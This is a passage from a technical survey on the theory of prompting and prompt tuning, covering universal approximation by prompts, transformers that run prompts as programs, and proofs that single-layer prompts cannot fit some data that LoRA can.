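A $\lambda$ of order $r^{-2}\log(n/\epsilon)$ makes the combined contribution of the distant tokens negligible. The other tokens lie within $2r$ of $x$, where $f$ differs from $f(x)$ by at most $2Lr$. Choosing $r=\epsilon/4L$ keeps the total error below $\epsilon$, and covering the sphere takes on the order of $(1/r)^s$ tokens. So $n=O(\epsilon^{-s})$ tokens are enough, and for $s=8$ halving the error takes 256 times as many.

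Petrov notes that a trained network typically needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-s}$ parameters, and leaves open whether prompting inherently needs more. For Lipschitz functions on a sphere, the number of parameters needed for prompting grows no faster than this, provided the head has the right weights.

The direct argument also lowers the prefix norm, from order $\epsilon^{-4}$ in the published proof to order $\epsilon^{-2}$ with a logarithmic factor. In this construction the norm must still grow as $\epsilon$ shrinks, because a sharper kernel needs a larger $\lambda$ in every token. Petrov suggests that this explains why trained prefixes tend to have larger norms than ordinary token embeddings, which is a reasonable guess, but he does not test it.

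### From single tokens to sequences

For functions of $m$ tokens, Petrov and colleagues use Johannes Schmidt-Hieber's version of the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem to rewrite a continuous function of many numbers as a function of a single number $R$. They compute $R$ by applying the same function $\psi$ to every input coordinate and adding the results with fixed weights. Only the step from $R$ to the output depends on the target function.

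One attention layer approximates $\psi$ for all coordinates in parallel. An MLP and a second attention layer add up the results, so that $R$ encodes the entire sequence. Each of $m$ further layers then computes one output token. The depth is $m+2$ regardless of the permitted error, whereas the table construction needs more layers for more accuracy. The thesis adds a version with only three attention layers, the last of which uses positional encodings to select which output to compute.

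This proof also has a gap. Petrov treats $\psi$ as Lipschitz, but its values lie in the Cantor set, which contains no interval. If $\psi$ were continuous on $[0,1]$, it would therefore be constant and carry no information about the input. So $\psi$ has jumps, and a continuous attention head can approximate it closely only away from them. The natural repair is to confine the errors to very narrow regions around finitely many jumps. This makes $d_p$ small, as in the table proofs, but does not control the error at every input.

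Petrov concedes that training on real data is very unlikely to produce the weights that the sequence construction needs. Abbasi and Hooshmand add that the work includes no optimisation or experiments, so it does not show whether gradient descent would find such prefixes even if the model had those weights.

### Solving for a prompt when the weights are random

Hsu and Lai take the model's weights as given instead of designing them, and look for prompt tokens that make the model approximate the Nadaraya-Watson estimator. The model is one softmax attention head with no MLP layer or residual connection. It reads a single input token, which contains the input $x$, the constant 1 and some zeros, and its prediction is one coordinate of the head's output.

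For fixed weights, the score between the input and a prompt token $p_i$ is linear in $p_i$, and so is the token's value. Let $A$ be the part of the query-key product that multiplies $x$ in the score, $a$ the part that multiplies the constant 1, and $w$ the row of the value matrix that produces the prediction. Matching the estimator term by term gives a system of linear equations for each token:

$$Ap_i=\frac{x_i}{h^2},\qquad a\cdot p_i=-\frac{\|x_i\|^2}{2h^2}+\beta,\qquad w\cdot p_i=y_i.$$

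The first two conditions set each prompt token's score, and the third sets its value. The input also attends to itself, which adds an unwanted term. The model's weights fix that term's score and value, so no prompt can remove it. Adding the logit shift $\beta$ to every prompt token's score makes the prompt's share of attention $e^\beta$ times larger relative to that term.

As an example, the system can be solved for the three-token $x^2$ prompt with the arbitrary weights $A=(1,2,0)$, $a=(0,1,-1)$ and $w=(1,0,1)$, and $\beta=5$. For the token at 0.5, the right-hand sides are 8, 3 and 0.25, and the solution is $p=(-1.5,\,4.75,\,1.75)$. The tokens for 0 and 1 are $(10,-5,-10)$ and $(-20,18,21)$. This head turns these vectors into the right scores and values, even though they don't resemble $x^2$. At the input 0.6, the head's attention to the input itself has score 2.56 and value 0.6. With $\beta=0$,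 that term would take 37% of the weight and raise the output to 0.48. With $\beta=5$, it takes 0.4%, and the output agrees with the kernel estimator's to three decimal places.

Every such system has a solution if the rows of $A$, together with $a$ and $w$, are linearly independent, which is Hsu and Lai's rank condition. If $w$ were a linear combination of the other rows, a token's location would determine its value, and the prompt could not set the two separately. Petrov's three blocks are designed to guarantee this independence. Hsu and Lai prove that weights drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution satisfy the condition with probability one, and they extend the result to models whose input and output maps are also random. When a token has more coordinates than there are equations, they use the shortest solution.

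This changes the order of the quantifiers. The theorem covers almost every head of this shape, so the transformer is given rather than constructed, and the prompt is chosen to fit its weights. No training is needed at any stage. Everything specific to the task comes from the samples encoded in the prompt, and the head only averages them.

### The cost in tokens and in norm

The result covers real-valued Hölder functions, which satisfy $|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\|x-x'\|^a$ for some exponent $a$ between 0 and 1. With $a=1$ these are the Lipschitz functions. The inputs lie on a curved surface of dimension $s$, possibly inside a space with many more coordinates, and the resources needed for the approximation depend mainly on $s$. Hsu and Lai draw $n$ sample points at random and allow noise in the recorded values.

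Two errors pull the bandwidth in opposite directions. Averaging over a distance $h$ blurs the function and adds a squared error of order $h^{2a}$. About $nh^s$ samples fall within that distance, so the noise left after averaging adds a squared error of order $1/(nh^s)$. The two balance at $h=n^{-1/(2a+s)}$. Up to logarithmic factors, the expected squared error is then

$$n^{-2a/(2a+s)}.$$

For Lipschitz functions, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as many tokens in dimension $s=1$ and 64 times as many in dimension $s=10$. Reducing the squared error from 0.1 to 0.01 in ten dimensions takes a million times as many tokens.

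No method with only $n$ noisy samples can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. This limit comes from the information in the samples, so it need not apply to a prompt designed by an engineer who knows $f$ exactly. The engineer could space the tokens evenly, and the direct argument for the sphere would then apply. Halving the squared error would take about 1.4 times as many tokens in one dimension and 32 times as many in ten. Hsu and Lai use one token per sample and leave open whether fewer would be enough.

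The tokens also have to grow. A sharper kernel needs scores of order $1/h^2$, and the logit shift has to keep pace, so with fixed weights the bound on each token's norm grows as $n^{2/(2a+s)}$. For Lipschitz functions in any dimension, this means that halving the squared error doubles the norm bound. Extra width can help. With random attention weights of variance 1 and tokens of $d_h$ coordinates, the bound is of order $n^{2/(2a+s)}/\sqrt{d_h}+1$. When the input and output maps are random as well, it is

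$$O\left(\frac{n^{2/(2a+s)}}{d_h}+\sqrt{d_h}\right).$$

The second term appears because a wide random model attends very strongly to its own input, and the prompt has to overcome that attention. The benefit of width depends on the unusually large weights. Networks meant for training commonly start with a weight variance near $1/d_h$, and with that variance, Hsu and Lai's estimate for random attention gives a norm bound that grows with $\sqrt{d_h}$ instead.

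### What happened in the experiments

Hsu and Lai tested the construction on functions on an ordinary sphere ($s=2$), using a random smooth target, noisy samples and tokens of 256 coordinates. The prompts they computed from the linear systems gave almost the same errors as the kernel estimator, and the errors fell at about the predicted rate of $n^{-1/2}$. This held whether only the attention weights were random or the entire model was.

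Hsu and Lai also trained prompts by gradient descent. When only the attention weights were random, the trained prompts improved slightly faster with length than the computed ones, so the construction probably uses longer prompts than necessary. When everything was random, training produced no useful prompts, and the short ones did worse than a model with trained weights and no prompt, whose error never improved. Hsu and Lai attribute this failure to numerical problems, because the large random weights produce scores too extreme for gradient descent. Solving the linear system still found a good prompt for each of these models.

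Without a prompt, a single attention head has only one token to attend to, so training its weights can produce only a linear function plus a constant. This baseline doesn't show how prompts compare with training an MLP layer, because the model had none. In the model with only random attention weights, Hsu and Lai instead froze a random prompt and trained the weights around it, and the results were at least as good as those of the trained prompts.

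The theorem also covers only one input token, one real-valued output and one attention layer, which is narrower than the phrase "random transformers" suggests. Hsu and Lai leave sequence outputs, MLP layers, residual connections, layer normalisation and greater depth for later work, and they do not assume that extra components help when the weights are random. The rank condition is also harder to meet in a language model than in their experiments, which use square query and key matrices. In LLaMA-7B, a token has 4,096 coordinates but each head compares tokens through only 128 numbers, so the condition can hold only for inputs that vary in at most 127 directions. For other inputs, a prompt can at best make such a head approximate functions of the 128 numbers it computes from the input.

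## Prompts that a fixed transformer runs as programs

A prompt can also describe how to compute a function, and the frozen transformer then carries out the computation. Such a description can be much shorter than a kernel prompt, which for $x^2$ has to list enough values of the function to cover the whole range of inputs. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), a precursor to this approach, constructs transformers that run programs written with a single flexible instruction. Two later constructions put the description in the prompt, one as a small neural network and the other as a program for a simple computer.

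### A neural network written in the prompt

Nakada, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering*, construct a seven-layer transformer that evaluates any ReLU network of a given width $d$ whose weights appear in the prompt. This "virtual" network has the form

$$g(z)=W_L\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{L-1}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\cdots\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1z)\cdots)\big).$$

The transformer's weights depend only on $d$. On each pass, it evaluates one virtual layer and appends the result to the sequence as a new token, so its seven layers can run a virtual network of any depth.

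The prompt stores each matrix as a sum of terms $vu^\top$. The reading vector $u$ turns the layer's input $z$ into a single number, $u\cdot z$, which then multiplies the writing vector $v$. Each vector takes up one prompt token, which also holds a tag for the vector's virtual layer and role. A matrix of rank $r$ therefore needs $2r$ tokens.

As an example, the function $0.5x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ is a bent line that agrees with $x^2$ at 0, 0.5 and 1. With the input written as $z=(x,1)$, six prompt tokens describe it:

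| Token | Vector | Virtual layer | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | writes the first neuron |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 1 | reads for the first neuron |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1 | writes the second neuron |
| 4 | (1, 0) | 1 | reads for the second neuron |
| 5 | (1, 0) | 2 | writes the output |
| 6 | (1, 0.5) | 2 | reads for the output |

The first neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$. For the input 0.6, attention at token 2 finds the input by its tag and computes the dot product $1\times0.6-0.5\times1=0.1$. The next attention layer copies this number to token 1. In the last layer, the final token adds up the writing vectors of virtual layer 1, each multiplied by its number. The second neuron contributes 0.6, so the sum is $(0.1,\,0.6)$, which becomes a new token.

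The next pass begins with MLP layers that apply ReLU to the new token. Both numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. For the input 0.3, it would turn the first neuron's $-0.2$ into 0. Tokens 5 and 6 then produce the output $0.1+0.5\times0.6=0.4$, while the true value is 0.36. The transformer evaluates the bent line exactly, so the error comes entirely from the difference between that line and $x^2$.

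To match tags, the construction uses four attention heads at a time. Suppose $a$ is a dot product no larger than $B$ in absolute value, and $k$ is the difference between the tag that attention is looking for and the tag it finds. The heads add up to

$$-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a+4B(k+\tfrac12)\big)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a+4B(k+\tfrac14)\big)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a+4B(k-\tfrac14)\big)+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a+4B(k-\tfrac12)\big),$$

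which equals $a$ when $k=0$ and 0 for every other whole number $k$. This works because Nakada and colleagues replace softmax with ReLU scores that need not sum to one. Softmax gives every token some positive weight, so it can't shut out the wrong tokens completely. *DeepThink* (2026), a proposal for a new kind of recurrent language model, describes later constructions that do use softmax attention, but they emulate their algorithms only approximately and cover a finite library chosen in advance.

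The bound $B$ has to exceed every intermediate value in the computation, and the $B$ that Nakada and colleagues use grows exponentially with the virtual depth. For twelve virtual layers and vectors of length up to 2, it is more than $2^{48}$, or about $3\times10^{14}$. Every token, including the input tokens, carries this number, so whoever encodes the inputs has to know roughly how large the virtual network's values will get. The positional encoding also supplies the tags, and Nakada and colleagues leave open how a model would work them out from an ordinary prompt.

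### How many tokens a smooth function takes

For functions of $p$ numbers with continuous, bounded derivatives up to order $\beta$, Nakada and colleagues combine their construction with a known theorem about deep ReLU networks. Up to logarithmic factors, a prompt of

$$\varepsilon^{-p/(2\beta)}$$

tokens keeps the error below a constant multiple of $\varepsilon$ at every input. For functions of ten numbers with $\beta=1$, halving the error takes about 32 times as many tokens, while the kernel prompt's bound in ten dimensions grows 1,024-fold. With $\beta=5$ it takes only about twice as many.

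The tokens have to be very wide, though. The theorem requires $d\ge1+17\beta^{p+1}3^pp$, which is just over ten million for $p=10$ and $\beta=1$, and about $5\times10^{14}$ for $\beta=5$. The numbers in the tokens also have to be precise. Specifying one of these functions to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-p/\beta}$ bits, but a prompt of the stated length contains only about the square root of that many numbers, so each number must carry more bits as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The number of passes grows at the same rate as the prompt, and Nakada and colleagues prove that this transformer cannot reach the same accuracy with substantially fewer passes.

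Changing one activation function removes the dependence on $\varepsilon$. In the first MLP layer, Nakada and colleagues replace ReLU with a function that is a triangular wave for positive inputs and $x/(1+|x|)$ for negative ones. With $d=36p(2p+1)$, an eight-layer transformer can then approximate every continuous function of $p$ numbers to any accuracy, using $24d$ prompt tokens and twelve passes. Functions of one number need 2,592 tokens, however small the permitted error. Greater accuracy now requires more digits in the prompt's numbers, just as a single sufficiently precise token could select any table in the lookup construction.

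Nakada and colleagues also use the theory to explain practical advice about prompts. In their experiments, longer worked examples raised GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 78% to 82.5%. That fits the theory, but so does a simpler explanation, that longer examples show more of the reasoning. Their theorem that irrelevant text ruins the approximation depends heavily on their choice to treat the extra tokens as another virtual layer with random weights and to read the answer after that layer.

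### A program written in ordinary tokens

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, use hard prompts and get exact answers. Their main theorem says that there is one transformer $\Gamma$ of finite size, with a finite vocabulary, such that every computable function $\varphi$ has a prompt $\pi_\varphi$ with

$$\mathrm{readout}\big(\mathrm{generate}_\Gamma(\pi_\varphi\cdot\mathrm{tokenize}(x))\big)=\varphi(x)$$

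for every input $x$ on which $\varphi$ is defined. A function is computable if some algorithm computes it. "Generate" means that the model writes one token after another until it writes a stop token, and "readout" extracts the answer from what it has written. The transformer and the two coding procedures are the same for every function, the prompt is the same for every input, and the input can have any length.

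The prompt is a program for a machine with two tapes, A and B. Each tape is an endless row of cells containing 0 or 1, with a head that points to one cell. An instruction can move a head one cell, write a 0 or a 1, halt, or jump to another instruction if the cell under a head has a given value. Most instructions take one token. A jump can go any distance, and giving each distance its own token would require an infinite vocabulary, so the prompt spells out the distance as a row of plus or minus signs. The vocabulary has 23 tokens.

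A program that flips a single bit shows how this works. The machine stores the bit 0 as the two cells 10 and the bit 1 as 11, to distinguish both from blank tape, which is all zeros. The program only has to change the second cell:

1. Move head A right.
2. If the cell contains 1, jump three instructions ahead.
3. Write 1.
4. Halt.
5. Write 0.
6. Halt.

The prompt has twelve tokens, including an opening and a closing marker. Given the input 1, the model generates tokens for moving right, making a successful jump (with three plus signs for its length), writing 0 and halting. It then outputs the answer, 0.

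The transformer has no tape, so it reconstructs the machine's state from this written record. Even the input arrives as a record of the moves and writes that would have put it on tape A. To find out where a head is, the transformer needs the number $s$ of right moves minus left moves, but attention computes averages, which gives $s/i$ after $i$ tokens. It can compute $1/i$ in the same way. Layer normalisation then rescales the pair $(s/i,\,1/i)$ to length one, and the result,

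$$\frac{(s,\,1)}{\sqrt{s^2+1}},$$

depends only on $s$. Two such vectors have a dot product of 1 if the head was at the same cell both times, and less than 1 otherwise. Hardmax attention can therefore look up earlier moments when the head was at a given cell.

The margins can be small, with the dot product for cells 100 and 101 less than 1 by only about five billionths. But they shrink only polynomially as the record gets longer, unlike the exponentially small gaps in Hu and colleagues' one-layer construction. If an algorithm takes $t(n)$ steps on inputs of length $n$, the transformer needs on the order of $\log(n+t(n))$ bits of precision. For a record of a million tokens, that is roughly 100 bits.

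The transformer writes at most on the order of $t(n)\log t(n)$ tokens, or $t(n)$ if the algorithm already runs on a two-tape machine. This nearly matches what is possible with a separate transformer for each task. The bound omits a factor that depends on the program, because the model writes out the length of every jump it makes. Qiu and colleagues translate a two-tape machine with 100 states into 2,701 instructions, so one jump can take more than 2,000 tokens.

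### Why the model has to write intermediate steps

These written steps are a form of chain of thought, the working that a language model writes before its answer. Qiu and colleagues argue that the theorem needs them because transformers cannot even compute parity without them. Parity is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and it depends on every bit because changing any one of them changes the answer. Intermediate steps make the task easy because the model can go through the string and keep a running answer.

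However, the parity example doesn't hold for their own model. The impossibility result applies to attention that picks out a single position, but their hardmax divides its weight equally among tied positions. This lets the last token compute parity in one pass. It can attend equally to the whole string, use the normalisation trick to recover the number of ones, $k$, and then attend to position $k$, where the positional encoding can record whether $k$ is odd.

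Intermediate steps are still necessary, for a more general reason. Suppose one transformer could compute every computable function in a single pass, given the right prompt. Let $D$ be the function that takes a prompt, runs the transformer with it as both prompt and input, and returns the opposite of the yes-or-no answer. A single pass always finishes, so $D$ is computable, and some prompt $p$ must make the transformer compute it. Given $p$ as input, $D$ would have to return the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. The same argument applies to any step limit fixed in advance. If the model can write for as long as it needs, there is no contradiction, because the computation on that input never ends.

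### Does the theorem only restate that universal computers exist?

In 1936, Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can run any other machine's program. Later researchers showed that transformers can simulate Turing machines. A transformer that simulates a universal machine can run whatever program its prompt contains. Qiu and colleagues concede that the existence of such a transformer is not hard to deduce from earlier results. They add an explicit and fairly simple construction, from which they derive the bounds on steps and precision.

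They also show that the computation happens when the transformer runs the prompt. The transformer can't store all the functions in its weights, as the lookup construction does, because there are infinitely many computable functions and it has finitely many parameters. The prompt can't list all the answers, because it is finite and there can be infinitely many inputs. The coding procedures can't do the computation either, because they run in time proportional to the length of what they encode or decode, and many computable functions take far longer.

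Unlike the approximation theorems, this result has no error term or limit on input length, and the prompt only needs to be as long as the program. It is compatible with Yu and colleagues' proof that hard prompts are not universal, because universality in that proof means being able to produce every possible set of answers, and most sets have no short program.

Attention is convenient for these constructions but not essential. Petrov and his co-authors proved in 2024 that recurrent models, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry forward an internal state, can also be universal approximators through prompting. The result covers classical recurrent networks, LSTMs and modern state space models. For the proof, they wrote a compiler that turns ordinary step-by-step programs into the weights of a recurrent model. Petrov suggests that recurrent models may be more efficient at this than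 transformers.

### Trained models as processors

As with the lookup table, nothing shows that training on text would produce such an interpreter, but some experiments use trained models. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the processor of a simple computer called a Lag system. At each step, the system reads the first two symbols of a string, looks up the rule for that pair, adds the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. They showed that 2,027 such rules are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, and found one system prompt with which Gemini applied every rule correctly.

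Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and got the same perfect result from a Llama 4 model. Each rule adds one symbol, except for 14 that add two, which lets the string grow and gives the machine unlimited memory.

A frozen, trained model with a fixed hard prompt can drive a universal computer, though the model itself only has to reproduce a finite table of 1,857 entries. The string serves as the memory, and a loop outside the model moves a two-symbol window along it and appends each output to the end. In ordinary text generation, the model instead continues from the most recent tokens.

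Lewandowski and colleagues also found that networks with random, untrained weights can apply all the rules if separately trained encoders and decoders translate the symbols for them. They conclude that training makes a model easier to program but doesn't add to what it can compute. They then argue that when a model fails at a task, the prompt is in principle at fault. That follows only if the model runs inside the loop, rather than answering a prompt in the usual way. Even a simple task could then require a very long program and an enormous number of steps.

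Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, reach a similar conclusion about random weights without an outer loop of this kind. They prove that a randomly initialised transformer can almost surely simulate any transformer in a given class, given a suitable choice of input embedding. Choosing the embedding allows more freedom than prompt tuning, because it changes how the model represents the input itself.

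## Why a trained MLP layer can fit data that no prompt can

A prompt can serve as an index, a list of samples or a program, but only if the frozen weights are able to use it. With a single ordinary transformer layer, Wang and colleagues prove that prompts can fail on just two training examples. Each example has two tokens, and both end in the same one:

$$X_1=[x_1,x_0],\qquad X_2=[x_2,x_0].$$

The layer has to return $y_1$ at $x_0$ in the first example and $y_2$ at $x_0$ in the second. For any layer that meets certain conditions, the tokens and outputs can be chosen so that no prompt, however long, makes the layer return both outputs. A trained MLP layer can fit the same two examples with only two hidden neurons.

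### What a prompt adds at a shared token

Let $a_i=\mathrm{Att}(x_0,X_i)$ be what $x_0$ collects from its own input when there is no prompt, and let $p=\mathrm{Att}(x_0,P)$ be what it would collect from the prompt alone. Attention takes a weighted average over all the tokens, so with the prompt in place

$$\mathrm{Att}(x_0,[P,X_i])=\lambda_i a_i+(1-\lambda_i)\,p,\qquad 0<\lambda_i<1,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the share of attention that stays on the input. Both examples have the same $x_0$ and the same prompt, so $p$ is the same vector in both. The prompt can affect the result at $x_0$ only through $p$ and through the total weight of its tokens, which determines how large $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are.

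A small example, made up for this text, shows the difficulty. Let all the attention matrices be the identity, with $x_0=(0,0)$, $x_1=(2,0)$ and $x_2=(0,2)$. The required outputs at $x_0$ are $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and the frozen MLP layer passes its input through unchanged. Since $x_0$ is zero, all its scores are zero and attention is a plain average. Without a prompt, the outputs are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. With $n$ prompt tokens that add up to $s$, they become

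$$\frac{(2,0)+s}{n+2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{(0,2)+s}{n+2}.$$

The prompt moves both outputs by the same amount, and its length shrinks the difference between them to $(2,-2)/(n+2)$. The targets differ by $(2,-2)$. The best choice of $s$ centres the two outputs on $(1,1)$, the midpoint of the targets, which leaves a mean squared error per entry of

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n+2}\right)^2.$$

That is 0.44 for one token and 0.81 for eight. The error without a prompt is 0.5, so any prompt of two or more tokens increases it. An MLP layer trained to compute $z+\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, which doubles positive coordinates, maps $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ to exactly the right outputs.

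As the prompt gets longer, both outputs approach the same vector. Yu and colleagues prove a related result for hard prompts. When the prompt is much longer than the task, the transformer is likely to give the same answer, taken from the prompt, to all queries with the same length and last token.

Extra length is especially harmful in the small example because a zero query gives every token the same score. With a nonzero $x_0$, a prompt's surplus tokens can get very low scores, so they have almost no effect. Extra length then does no harm, but it still can't make $p$ differ between the two examples.

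### Two cones that do not meet

The general proof works backwards from the required outputs. Suppose first that the MLP layer is invertible, so that exactly one vector $z_i$ leads to each output $y_i$. Attention then has to produce $t_i=z_i-x_0$, because the residual connection adds $x_0$ back. Solving for the prompt's contribution gives

$$p=\frac{t_i-\lambda_i a_i}{1-\lambda_i}.$$

So $p$ is a positive multiple of $t_i$ plus a positive multiple of $-a_i$. The vectors of this form make up a cone, a flat wedge between the directions $t_i$ and $-a_i$. Each example has its own cone, and $p$ must lie in both. Wang and colleagues choose $x_1$ and $x_2$ so that the cones have no vector in common.

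Four coordinates are enough to see how. Let

$$t_1=(1,0,0,0),\quad t_2=(0,1,0,0),\quad a_1=(0,0,1,0),\quad a_2=(0,0,0,1).$$

In the first example, the input contributes a positive amount to the third coordinate, where the target is zero, so the third coordinate of $p$ must be negative to cancel it. In the second example, the input's contribution and the target are both zero in the third coordinate, so the third coordinate of $p$ must be zero. No vector $p$ satisfies both conditions. The general argument does the same calculation with dot products. If $a_1$ is perpendicular to $a_2$, $t_1$ and $t_2$, the first example requires $p\cdot a_1$ to be negative and the second requires it to be zero.

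Enough copies of one well-chosen prompt token would exactly fit either example by itself, since $p$ would have to lie in only one cone.

The earlier two-dimensional example is degenerate because its cones are two straight lines that cross at the origin, so the cone argument alone does not exclude $p=0$. The condition $\lambda_i < 1$ does exclude it. With $p=0$, attention can only shrink $(1,0)$, so it cannot reach the target $(2,0)$.

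The remaining step is to find inputs that give $a_1$ and $a_2$ the right directions. Wang and colleagues show that for almost every $x_0$ and any direction $c$, some second token makes the attention output parallel to $c$. They use the token $x_1=\alpha W_v^{-1}c-x_0$ (leaving out the output matrix $W_o$), and argue that some value of $\alpha$ must work because the output changes continuously with it. This value can also be found directly by setting the scores of $x_0$ and $x_1$ equal. Each token then gets half the weight, the two $W_vx_0$ terms cancel, and the output is $\alpha c/2$. This fails if $x_0$ always has score zero against itself, because $\alpha$ is then zero too. Meyer and colleagues restate the theorem with a condition on the query and key matrices that prevents this.

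### The conditions on the layer

The theorem covers a layer with one attention head whose query, key and value matrices have full rank, so they lose no information about a vector. It also assumes that the MLP layer can produce each required output from some vector, since otherwise the task would be trivially impossible, and that attention keeps the two examples distinct.

The last condition makes it possible to choose $a_1$ and $a_2$. An MLP layer that isn't invertible may map many vectors to $y_1$ or $y_2$, and the cone argument has to exclude all of them. Wang and colleagues therefore require that these vectors, after subtracting $x_0$, span at most $d-2$ dimensions. If the MLP layer is invertible, there are only two such vectors, so $d\ge4$ is enough.

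A sufficient test for invertibility is

$$\|W_1\|_2\,\|W_2\|_2<1,$$

where the spectral norm $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. When the test holds, the ReLU part of the MLP layer changes by less than its input does. Two different inputs can't then have the same output, because the change in the ReLU part would have to cancel the whole difference between them.

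Wang and colleagues call this a mild condition and cite evidence that trained weight matrices tend to have small norms, but that seems optimistic. In a freshly initialised BERT-base, with 768 coordinates, 3,072 hidden neurons and random weights with a standard deviation of about 0.02, the product is already above 2. In their experiment, they rescaled the MLP matrices to meet the condition.

However, a layer can fail the test and still be invertible. In one of the paper's examples, the entries of the MLP matrices are all ones, and the product of the norms is far above 1. This layer adds the same amount to every coordinate. That amount depends only on the sum of the coordinates, and a larger input sum always gives a larger output sum, so each output comes from only one input. Four dimensions are therefore enough here as well, although Wang and colleagues allow for two inputs per output and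 so require six.

### The experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the theorem on a randomly initialised layer with one head and ten coordinates per token. For each of three datasets, they drew $x_0$ and the two outputs at random, built $x_1$ and $x_2$ as in the proof, and ran training five times. Adding prompt tokens beyond a certain length did not reduce the error further. Training the MLP layer brought the error almost to zero on all three datasets, and a rank-two LoRA update to the same layer brought it below $10^{-10}$.

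Whatever its length, a prompt acts on $x_0$ only through the ten coordinates of $p$ and the prompt's total weight. These eleven numbers cannot in general be adjusted to match the 20 numbers in the two outputs. The plateau is therefore not due to a lack of trainable parameters, since a prompt of ten tokens already has 100. Gradient descent may also have missed the best prompts, so the height of the plateau does not measure exactly what prompts can do. The theorem guarantees only that no prompt fits the data perfectly.

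This limit depends on the shared token. It does not apply to Hsu and Lai's prompts because a single token holds the entire input, so the prompt's contribution can differ between inputs.

### Would a stronger MLP layer rescue the prompt?

Hu and colleagues object that the two-example result depends on full-rank attention matrices and a weak MLP layer. They are right about the MLP layer. If the frozen MLP layer in the two-dimensional example triples its input instead of passing it through, a single prompt token of zeros fits both examples. Attention produces $(2/3,0)$ and $(0,2/3)$, and the MLP layer turns these into $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$.

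A stronger frozen layer does not necessarily solve the problem, though. The tripling layer fails on targets of $(9,0)$ and $(0,9)$ because they differ by $(9,-9)$, while the layer's two outputs never differ by more than $(3,-3)$. With four or more coordinates, the cone argument applies directly to the tripling layer because tripling is invertible. The transformer that Hu and colleagues construct avoids this problem because its MLP layer can turn tiny differences in attention output into any required difference in the final output.

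Lowering the rank of the value matrix limits prompts further. With one head, it confines $p$ to a smaller space, so if the MLP layer is invertible, no prompt can fit even a single example whose target $t_1$ lies outside that space. Wang and colleagues need full rank only to construct their inputs.

In an appendix, Hu and colleagues accept that prompts are limited in transformers not designed for prompt tuning. They restate the two-example theorem for any pretrained one-layer transformer with full-rank attention, dropping the condition on the MLP layer. That version is false because an MLP layer can map every vector to zero, for example by adding $-\mathrm{ReLU}(z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ to $z$. Every prompt then fits every dataset whose target outputs are all zero.

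Their explanation also skips a step. They say that once a prompt fits the first example, $p$ is fixed and can't be adjusted for the second. But an engineer would choose the prompt with both examples in mind, and only the argument about the two cones shows that this doesn't help.

### Several heads, and outputs that are only nearly right

Wang and colleagues say that their theorem extends directly to layers with several heads. That isn't obvious, because the prompt contributes a separate vector in each head. Meyer and colleagues prove a version for $h$ heads that also drops the full-rank assumption, which they consider especially strong. In BERT-base, each head's value matrix has rank at most 64, while a token has 768 coordinates.

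The proof uses $h+1$ examples that share the token $x_0$. In each example, each head collects one vector from the input, for a total of $h(h+1)$ vectors. The targets for the attention output are $h+1$ vectors perpendicular to all of these and to one another. Removing every component in the span of the input vectors leaves the targets unchanged, so a prompt can reach them only if each is a combination of what remains of the $h$ vectors that the heads collect from the prompt. Those $h$ vectors span at most $h$ dimensions, but $h+1$ perpendicular targets need $h+1$, so no prompt can reach them all.

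Such targets exist whenever $d>h^2+2h$. BERT-base has twelve heads, so $d$ must be greater than 168. The result holds for any inputs that share the token, whereas Wang and colleagues have to construct their inputs. It still assumes that the MLP layer passes the test on its weight norms, although the paper's introduction claims that the result needs no assumptions.

For a layer with one head, Meyer and colleagues also show that allowing a small error doesn't save the prompt. Let $r$ be the length of the shorter of two such targets. At least one attention output then misses its target by $r/2$ or more. The MLP layer can shrink this error, but only to

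$$\frac{r}{2}\big(1-\|W_1\|_2\,\|W_2\|_2\big).$$

In the example with four coordinates, $r=1$, so one of the attention outputs is always off by at least 0.5.

Meyer and colleagues describe the outputs a prompt can reach on a single layer as "more or less a hyperplane" of the space of all outputs. A hyperplane has one dimension fewer than the space around it, but the reachable set usually has far fewer dimensions than that. Heads normally have size $d/h$, so at a shared token the prompt acts through $d/h$ numbers and one total weight in each head, or $d+h$ numbers across all heads. A pair of outputs has $2d$ numbers. For BERT-base, the prompt has at most 780 numbers with which to match 1,536, while a hyperplane would have 1,535 dimensions.

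This count holds for any MLP layer. In any one-layer transformer with heads of the usual size and fewer heads than coordinates, almost every pair of outputs at a shared token is impossible to reach exactly. A sufficiently elaborate MLP layer can still let prompts come close, by bending the reachable set so that it passes near the other outputs, much as a long winding line can pass near every point of a square without filling it. In Hu and colleagues' transformer, whose single head has size one, the prompt acts on a shared token through only two numbers, which the wide MLP layer after attention decodes.

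### Comparing prompts and LoRA by parameter count

The two-example theorem assumes that the examples share a token. For datasets without a shared token, Wang and colleagues study how many trainable parameters each method needs to memorise the last output token of $N$ examples.

For LoRA they give an upper bound. If attention keeps the examples distinct and the MLP layer has at least $N$ hidden neurons, a low-rank update to the MLP layer can memorise all of them. The construction projects the vectors that leave attention onto a single direction, chosen so that the examples become $N$ different numbers $u_1<u_2<\dots<u_N$. It then resets $N$ neurons to compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(u-b_k)$, with thresholds

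$$b_1<u_1<b_2<u_2<\dots<b_N<u_N.$$

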